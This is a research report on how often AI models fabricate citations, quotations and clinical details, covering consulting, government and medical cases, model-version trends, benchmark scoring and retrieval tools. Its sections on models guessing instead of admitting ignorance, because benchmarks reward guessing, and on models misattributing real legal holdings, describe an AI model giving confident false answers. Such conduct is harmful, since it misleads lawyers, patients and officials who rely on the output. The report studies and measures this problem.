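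Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, tested whether 50 well-known findings about language models still hold. One came from a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely fabricate citations. In a blog post on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' fabrication rates as at or near zero.

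Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", but that label is weaker evidence than the results for the best models. They call a finding expired when the fitted trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a model that invented one citation in ten could still fit the label. They also note that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models, and that some models still fabricate citations.

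Queen and Zou tested the output of models, some released as late as September 2026, while the audits examined papers that scientists had published. Zhao's arXiv data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, so none of the audits could include a paper written with the newest models Queen and Zou tested.

Journals add a further delay. Turner cites a study of AI in education that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. PLOS One received the study in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. Many biomedical papers that appeared in early 2026 must likewise contain references that their authors collected in 2025 or before. The rate of one in 277 is therefore weak evidence about current tools, and journal rates could keep rising for months after authors switch to more reliable models.

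Earlier improvements in models did not stop the rise, but an error rate near zero would be harder to offset with heavier AI use or less checking. If AI already supplies a tenth of a paper's references, its share can grow at most tenfold. A fiftyfold fall in the error rate would outweigh that growth even if authors stopped checking half of what they check now. This holds only if authors use the better models. Those who rely on weaker ones, or paste from reference lists they generated a year ago, will keep adding fabrications.

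The headline is probably right about the leading models but premature about the scientific literature. No audit yet shows a fall in the published rate of invented references, though a fall during 2026 is plausible, especially since recorded court decisions about fabrications have already declined. Any fall should appear first on preprint servers, where papers can go online soon after they are written. Repeating Zhao's analysis on arXiv papers from autumn 2026 would be a good test. If the excess there is still growing, better models have not yet been enough to stop it. If it has dropped well below 0.39%, the rate in journals should fall some months later.

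Some invented references will keep appearing in new papers even if AI models stop producing them, because authors copy references from earlier papers. Sakai and colleagues warn that Google Scholar and reference managers can also pass invented entries on to people who never used a chatbot.

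## What is known about consulting, medicine, journalism and government?

Consulting firms, hospitals, newspapers and governments have no equivalent of arXiv or PubMed Central, where a program can check millions of reference lists. Medical notes are confidential, and many consulting reports cite their sources too loosely for software to trace. The evidence is therefore mostly individual cases, plus some small studies of medical notes and a manual check of 200 newspaper articles.

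### Consulting reports

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The list appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of letters and emails that it had to disclose under freedom of information law. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title, in support of a design principle, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Newsday (2025) adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

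Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had described the errors as poor transcription and never told it that AI was the cause. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, or 22% of the A$440,000 contract price reported by Newsday. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The firm corrected the citations and the court summary but stood by all its findings and recommendations.

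A KPMG report from October 2025 mainly misrepresented real sources. It described how companies serve customers with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had altered or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero then checked the 33 traceable sources against KPMG's claims and found that 12 supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. In one of those 14 sources, "agents" referred to human employees, not AI.

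GPTZero sells the checking software it used, so it gains from finding errors. But four organisations that appear in KPMG's report, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report.

Several similar cases have followed. Information Age reports that EY retracted a 2025 report on fraud in loyalty schemes, but that The Canberra Times had already used it in a news story. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes fabricated citations in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, November 2026) reports an accusation that an Accenture paper contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

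The timing of this apparent wave partly reflects when people began to look. GPTZero built an automated system to find and scan public reports from the major consulting firms, and it publishes its investigations one at a time. KPMG's report had been public for nearly eight months before GPTZero exposed it. Development Corporate, a business website, says GPTZero has analysed more than 3,000 consulting documents and found six reports with serious problems. That would be about one in 500, but six is only the number GPTZero had identified by then. The published cases don't show whether the problem is growing, which would require a full list of results with each report's publication date.

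### Government documents

In August 2026, an American federal judge granted in part a request to temporarily block the health department's new rules for teenage pregnancy prevention grants (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Of the seven articles cited in the department's grant documents, two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named, according to HealthDay (2026). Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this is an inference from the errors, not proof that the department used AI.

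The harm from those citations is hard to isolate. Common Dreams reports that Cooper did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already ended. But the department wanted to fund abstinence programmes and might well have ended the grants without the fake studies. In court, the false citations mostly hurt the department itself, though Cooper also had other grounds for his ruling, including evidence that teaching only abstinence generally does not work.

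In May 2025, The Washington Post examined an earlier White House report on children's health, led by the same department's head, the health secretary, and found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. HealthDay adds that at least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes linked to dead pages, though a dead link may once have led to a real source.

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a publication by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. It also reports that South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found problems with at least 6 of its 67 academic citations.

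### News articles

The best measurement for journalism comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The researchers checked 100 articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

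Only some of those errors are strictly fabrications, and human reporters appear to make similar mistakes, judging by the 5% rate. The two groups may also come from different kinds of newspapers, so AI may not explain the whole gap. But a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The same study found that AI use in opinion articles at reputable newspapers had grown 25-fold in the three years to September 2025. Most of those articles mixed human and AI writing, and the 41% rate may not apply to them.

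Some websites routinely publish fabrications. Over two months in 2026, News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Josh Richman of the EFF exposed them in an article listed on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page. Invented employees are easier to detect than invented bystanders, because an organisation knows who works for it.

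### Medical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the largest manual study of AI-written clinical notes, by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated, with 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing a hallucination and an 18% chance of containing a serious one. The real shares are probably lower because errors cluster, and an average over 18 set-ups does not describe any single product.

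Studies that count whole documents have found lower rates, but their samples are small.

| Study | Sample | Documents with invented content | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | 50 notes | 1 | 6 omissions |
| Grolleau and colleagues, 2026 | 100 summaries | 2 | 25 omissions |
| Orthopaedic office | 68 notes | 1 | 5 notes with misattributed words |

The first two rows come from *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, and the third from *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*. Song's single case described procedures that had not taken place, and the orthopaedic case was a three-word phrase that nobody had spoken. With samples this small, the true rate could be well below 1% or as high as 7 to 10%. The studies also used different tools for different tasks, and *Beyond human ears* points out that some researchers count omissions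 as hallucinations while others do not. The studies therefore cannot show whether scribes are improving.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on a trial in outpatient clinics. Of the staff who answered a survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said the hallucinations were frequent. Some hallucinations involved medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed.

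Fabrications may be more dangerous than other errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, recorded 19 hallucinations. Reviewers rated five of the six fabrications as major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context.

None of these studies shows that an invented entry injured a patient, and their severity ratings describe only the harm an error could cause. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024, evaluated 356 of them, and rated the harm each error might cause if nobody corrected it. These ratings apply to drafts, and the doctor's review may remove most of the danger.

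The lack of proven injuries is only weak evidence of safety, because researchers have rarely been able to find them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and a doctor who overlooks a false allergy when signing a note may overlook it again in an audit. To detect harm, researchers would have to compare recordings of consultations with the signed notes, then follow the patients' treatment.

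Asgari, Song and Grolleau all found more omissions than hallucinations, although the Japanese study recorded only one omission. Omissions don't count as fabrications but can be just as harmful, so a scribe that invented less but left out more would not necessarily be safer.

### Incident databases and insurance claims

The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are public databases that collect AI incidents of all kinds. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 entries from them, each represented by one media article. Such collections are likely to include a famous consulting firm's mistake but not a false entry in one patient's file, so comparing fields within them gives little evidence of where fabrications are most common.

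Trends are also hard to read because databases can date the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates the KPMG case to 28 October 2025, when KPMG published its report, although staff created the entry on 30 June 2026. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) dates it to June 2026. Dating by publication is better for testing whether newer models cause fewer incidents, but it undercounts recent incidents until they are discovered. The AI Incident Database also lists KPMG's use of AI as unconfirmed, so even this well-known case may not belong in a strict count.

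Professional liability insurers, who cover firms against claims over bad work, could see cases that never reach the press, and their payouts would help measure what each case cost. But claims would arrive late and would leave out losses that firms absorb themselves, as a large firm might with a refund the size of Deloitte's. The number of claims would also rise if more firms bought cover, so tracking the trend would require claims per insured firm, with fabrication by AI recorded as the cause.

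### Are fabrications more common where no index exists?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the errors they measured in science are probably more common in government reports, legal filings, clinical documentation, company knowledge bases and journalism. Invented references get into scientific papers despite large publication indexes, strong citation norms and editorial review, so fields without these defences should do worse. This is an inference, since their audit covered only scientific papers.

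We can't tell from the known cases whether bad references are more common in government documents than in academic papers. ENISA's 26 bad footnotes are 5% of its total and South Africa's six are 9%, compared with an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv. But those documents made the news because someone had found errors in them, whereas the arXiv figure is an average across papers.

A missing index also affects the share of errors that go uncaught more directly than the error rate. An AI scribe works from a recording of the conversation, which is easier than recalling references from memory, and the doctor who checks the draft was in the room. Legal filings also fit the argument poorly, because anyone can look up a cited case in a public database. Zhao and colleagues are more convincing when they say that errors outside science are harder to detect and less likely to be corrected. Higher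 prevalence is plausible for consulting and government reports, where readers seldom check footnotes, but doubtful for medical notes. Checking a random sample of public reports by hand would answer much of the question.

### Why harm can rise while incidents fall

The number of fabrication incidents is a poor measure of harm because their consequences differ so much. A reader who catches a false reference in time may lose an hour checking it. Deloitte's errors led the firm to give a refund and occupied senior officials for weeks. A false drug allergy could deny a patient the best treatment, and an invented medication could lead to a wrong prescription.

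Suppose that in one year 10,000 minor fabrications cost $100 each and 10 serious ones cost $1 million each. The total is $11 million, with $10 million from the serious ones. The next year, the minor cases fall to 5,000 and the serious ones rise to 15. Total harm grows by 41%, to $15.5 million, even though the number of incidents falls by about half.

Such a shift could happen if AI use grew fastest in high-stakes work, or if the first errors to disappear were obvious ones that rarely misled anyone. Conversely, incidents could rise while harm fell if hospitals checked AI notes more carefully but invented references kept spreading through minor papers. The average also depends on how widely a fabrication spreads, since one invented statistic in a respected firm's report can mislead every journalist and official who repeats it.

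## Do newer models fabricate less?

The error rate per use is the term of the harm formula that AI developers influence most directly. It has fallen a long way since 2023, though not steadily. A model's error rate depends on how much it has learned and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Recent models have improved more consistently in knowledge than in avoiding guesses.

### Why models guess

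Some invention is a by-product of how models learn, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting an even mix of true statements and plausible false ones. They prove that, roughly,

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted

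A model that misclassifies 10% of statements as true or false would write false ones at least about 20% of the time. This holds when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Models have the most trouble telling true from false when facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that never saw the date in training cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The volume and page number of a court case are about as arbitrary as a birthday, so models probably have the same trouble with obscure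 cases.

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

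They propose charging for wrong answers. The test sets a confidence threshold t, tells the model what it is, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%.

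Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, one guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time, and the other abstains.

| | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −20 | 60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that gives 30 of them ranks higher. A developer that trains a model to top such a ranking will tend to produce one that guesses.

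The right threshold for professional work is probably high, because a lawyer who is missing a citation has to search for one, while an invented citation can lead to a fine. Demir says nobody seems to have measured how these two harms compare in legal research, and expects the answer to vary with the user, the case and the court.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether newer models fabricate fewer legal citations comes from Liu and colleagues at Princeton. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI fabrications. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

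| Model | Period | Citations to missing or misnamed cases | Chance of at least one in a ten-citation draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2023 | About 25% | 94% |
| Best GPT-4o release | Mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column uses the formula for whole documents and is probably somewhat too high, because errors cluster. GPT-5.1's error rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's but more than five times that of the best GPT-4o release. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

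Liu and colleagues do not establish why the rate went back up. Newer models also put more citations in each document, and they cite lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5 did. But a GPT-4o model cited the least-known cases of all the models tested, so obscurity alone does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse.

Each of the eight models was at one time the default for free ChatGPT users, so the test is a good guide to what self-represented litigants were using, but it covers only one company, leaves out stronger paid models and stops in late 2025. In a blog post on the research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that error rates in free systems have stagnated. That fairly describes mid-2024 to late 2025, but not the whole period since 2023, and it may no longer be true.

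In Queen and Zou's retest, recent models rarely invented references, which suggests a large improvement since then. Scientific papers and court cases are different enough that the result may not hold for law, but it makes it unlikely that the rise seen in GPT-5.1 began a lasting trend.

### Why some audits find far higher rates

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the 375,440 citations they received. The share that failed ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Another audit, of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models in four academic fields, found rates between 11.4% and 56.8%. The lowest rate in each audit is still higher than GPT-5.1's rate in the Princeton test.

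The main reason is probably the task. A model writing a brief or a review can choose to cite works that appear often in its training text. A model asked directly for references in a narrow field has to fill a list, and it may know only a few suitable papers. Xu and colleagues found that the failure rate differed by 51 percentage points between the easiest and hardest areas of computer science. In the ten-model audit, no model offered citations unless the prompt called for them.

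Differences in how studies count fabrications also matter. The ten-model audit used loose automatic title matching, which probably failed to recognize many real papers. Court cases are also easier to look up than papers, because each has a standard reference and a few databases cover most of them.

These audits are therefore weak evidence of how often fabrications appear in ordinary drafts, but they are useful for comparing models on the same task. The ten-model audit found that larger models within a family tended to fabricate less, but newer models did not always fabricate less than the ones they replaced. This fits the Princeton results. A larger model can store more rare facts, but a new release may be a smaller, cheaper model or one more likely to guess.

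### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is the most current comparison of leading models. It tests factual knowledge in law, health, business, software and other subjects. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, so net scores run from −100 to 100. This scoring corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai's scheme.

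Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, at 59% in November. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates of any model, at 4%.

These numbers do not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate as

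wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it measures guessing rather than ignorance. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that size knows far less than Astra but can still score well by declining to answer.

The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Three 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable show why both parts matter.

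| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | 12 |

The first two rows use figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September. Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5, but it also guessed more often and gave more wrong answers, so its net score did not change. The hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its net score. A net score of 67 with 79 right answers implies about 12 wrong ones, which is 57% of the 21 questions it did not get right. Fable 5.2 was tested on harder questions, because Artificial Analysis had removed those that most models could answer, so the true improvement is larger than the table suggests.

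Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model, but it does not give the fewest wrong answers. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Argon would give at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, even if it got none right. If the penalty for each wrong answer were nine points, which corresponds to a 90% threshold, Fable 5.2's score would fall to about −29, while Argon's would be above zero as long as it got at least 27% of the questions right. Fable might guess less if its instructions stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, so −29 is not a forecast of its score on such a test. Still, the best model for a user who mostly wants answers may not be the best for a user who most needs to avoid false ones.

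Leading models have improved a great deal in a year. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one.

The tendency to guess, however, has both fallen and risen in newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The comparison is imperfect because easy questions had been removed from the test, but that should affect accuracy much more than the hallucination rate, so at least part of the rise is probably real. The Decoder reports that the rate also rose for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by 14 points to 50%, even though its net score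 was 7 points higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Kalai's argument helps explain this. On a test that deducts one point per error, a developer can raise a model's score by adding knowledge even if the model also guesses more. Some tests now give developers a stronger incentive to reduce fabrication. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A model can therefore fail a whole task because of a doubtful citation, which is closer to what happens to a lawyer.

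### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI reports much lower numbers for the same models. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini found that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate.

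A few percentage points is a lot when the rate itself is 4%. Astra hallucinated about a third or about a fifth as often as its predecessor, depending on which pair of figures one uses. The test is also hard for outsiders to assess. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives almost no details of the test, not even the number of items. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged, which may be harder than everyday requests.

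OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% for the same model do not contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of its calculation. Both sets of figures show Astra doing much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measures what share of citations Astra would invent in a brief or a consultancy report.

The same caution applies to the comparison with Queen and Zou. OpenAI's models can guess on more than half of the hard questions they fail to answer correctly and still rarely invent a reference in a literature review. Artificial Analysis chooses the questions in its test, including many that most models cannot answer, whereas a model writing a review can leave out papers it is unsure about. A high hallucination rate is more worrying when the user demands a specific fact, such as a precedent for an unusual argument when there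 may be none.

### When the right case is missing

Demir's October 2026 experiment tests that situation directly. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the test hides the citing court's description of what that case decided (its holding). A model has to pick the hidden holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

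| Model | Correct on the original test | Picked a wrong holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Every one of these models chose a wrong holding more than a third of the time, although the instructions allowed them not to choose one. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM 5.3 Flash did about equally well on the original test, but Haiku was far more likely to pick a wrong holding when no right one was available. Greater legal knowledge evidently does not make a model more likely to report that it has found nothing. OpenAI's small models have improved somewhat. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, picked a wrong holding in 86%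 of these items, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna, from 2026.

The results exaggerate the problem for the best systems. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models and ran those that could reason at their lowest reasoning level above none. The multiple-choice format may also encourage models to pick an answer. Every option was a real holding, so the experiment is better evidence that models will misrepresent a real case to fit an argument than that they will invent one.

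A cautious model can also miss right answers. Demir tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items without a right answer. But it chose "none" in 26% of the items that had one, far more often than any model in the table. A lawyer using such a tool would waste time on many unnecessary searches.

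Training can make a model better at judging whether an item has a right answer, even if it does not make the model more cautious. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 similar items, some of them without a right answer. On items that had a correct holding, the model wrongly chose "none" 58% of the time before training and 7% afterwards. Its wrong picks rose from 22% to 38%, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it became much better at telling the two kinds of item apart. The chance that it gave "none" a higher probability for an item without a right answer than for one with a right answer rose from 66% to 89%. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. This is encouraging for narrow tasks like this one, though Demir tested the model only on the kind of items it had trained on.

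### Knowledge, caution and the choice of model

Greater knowledge is the most dependable source of improvement. Each new Claude Fable model answered more questions correctly than the last, and GPT-6 Astra had more knowledge than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more knowledge has fewer occasions to guess, but some will remain because no model's knowledge will cover every obscure case, and the precedent a user wants may not exist.

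Developers largely determine what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. When Google's leading models fail to answer a question correctly, they give a wrong answer about one time in 25 instead of leaving it unanswered. OpenAI's and Anthropic's do so more than half the time. This gap between companies with similar technology suggests that much lower rates are already possible, though models would leave more questions unanswered. Whether other developers follow will depend on what customers and benchmarks reward, and new releases may again guess more than their predecessors.

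Third, the error rate depends on which models people use. Suppose that a model with an error rate of 0.5% supplies 80% of the citations in professional documents, and a weaker one with a 10% error rate supplies the rest. The average error rate is 2.4%, and the weaker model accounts for five sixths of the fabrications. If the better model stopped fabricating, total fabrications would fall by only a sixth. Moving half of the weaker model's users to the better one would reduce the total by about 40%.

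Improvements in the top models do reach cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training both models with methods similar to Astra's, including those that improved Astra's factual accuracy, and GPT-6.2 Sol now guesses slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra at a quarter of the price. Luna's 67% in Demir's test shows that the cheapest models can still be unreliable, at least on a low reasoning setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that free chatbots should decline legal requests they cannot handle or pass them to a stronger model. Running their 92 prompts on the free chatbots of late 2026 would show how much of the improvement has reached people who rely on free chatbots.

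## Do search and retrieval tools remove the problem?

A model that has to recall a citation from memory may guess. With retrieval, it first searches a database or the web, then answers from the documents it finds. Sellers of legal software promoted this as a cure. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Thomson Reuters executive who said in early 2024 that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Well-designed tools have nearly eliminated invented sources, but not errors about what real sources say.

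### How retrieval works and where errors enter

Suppose a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case. Without retrieval, the model produces a plausible year from whatever it absorbed in training. With retrieval, the software works in two steps:

1. It searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, by keyword or by similarity of meaning.
2. It gives the best matches to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

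The search can find the wrong document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research tool, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Matching on wording is unreliable in law, because even a passage on the right subject may come from the wrong state or from a decision that a later court overruled.

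The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's research tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights in the digital goods they created in the game Second Life. The passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant in the case.

Finally, the model can rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved document. This is most likely when its training text often stated a general rule and the document contains a rare exception. Outsiders can rarely prove that this happened. For example, Westlaw's tool once described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Magesh and colleagues think this apparent invention came from a 1996 court decision that the search had found.

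### Who writes the reference?

In many systems the model writes the reference itself after looking at the search results, so it can still garble a title or add a paper that the search never found. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a safer design:

1. The database gives every passage an identifier.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only an identifier after each claim.
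3. Ordinary code checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the search returned.
4. The code replaces the identifier with the stored reference.

The model cannot invent an author or a title because it never writes either, and a made-up identifier fails the third step. But the stored record may still contain mistakes, and the cited passage may not support the claim.

In 2026, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references, 50 each from the academic search tools Consensus and Undermind, using software that compares references with official records. The software matched 93 with high confidence, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. Tay checked the other seven by hand and found that all were real works with faulty records, such as a missing DOI or an altered title.

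Tay found no invented references among 100, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is still far below the 14% or more that Xu and colleagues found when models wrote computer science references without searching. Tay also cites two 2024 studies that found essentially no invented references in similar tools. But Tay checked only whether the references exist, not whether they support the claims they are cited for.

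General chatbots cannot easily adopt this design, because they search the open web, which contains fake references, instead of a fixed collection of checked records. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that had cited it. The paid version identified the paper as fake only some of the time.

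Curated databases are safer but can still contain fabricated cases. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* as a warning. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's text and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days.

### References from chatbots that search the web

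Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models that could search the web but wrote the references themselves. For each of 931 real papers, they gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and author names and asked for the BibTeX entry, a structured reference that many scientists paste into their manuscripts.

The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Most errors were omissions or partial mistakes. The models invented 1.8% of the details, most often page numbers and publication types, and took another 1.0% from a different paper or version. Because the prompts named real papers, the experiment could not measure how often a model with search invents a whole paper.

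The models got 92.7% of details right for famous papers but 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new for the models to have learned. They searched for more than 97% of those recent papers, so failing to search does not explain the drop. They apparently did well on famous papers partly because they remembered them. Accuracy dropped about 10 percentage points for Gemini and 39 for Claude, which suggests that better search can prevent much of the drop.

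Rao and Callison-Burch's fix resembles the identifier design. Their software fetches the publisher's record of each paper, and the model corrects its entry against that record. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. But the software looked up papers by the web address or DOI in the researchers' own dataset, which ordinary users may not have. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier and fetch the record themselves while searching, their share of correct details rose only from 80.9% to 85.3%, and they introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been right.

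### How often did legal research tools hallucinate?

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools. They registered their plan and questions before testing, then graded every answer by hand. They tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and AI-Assisted Research from Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters also owns, in late May.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement or cited even one source that did not support the claim. This definition is much broader than fabrication. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool did not answer the question or gave no sources for its claims.

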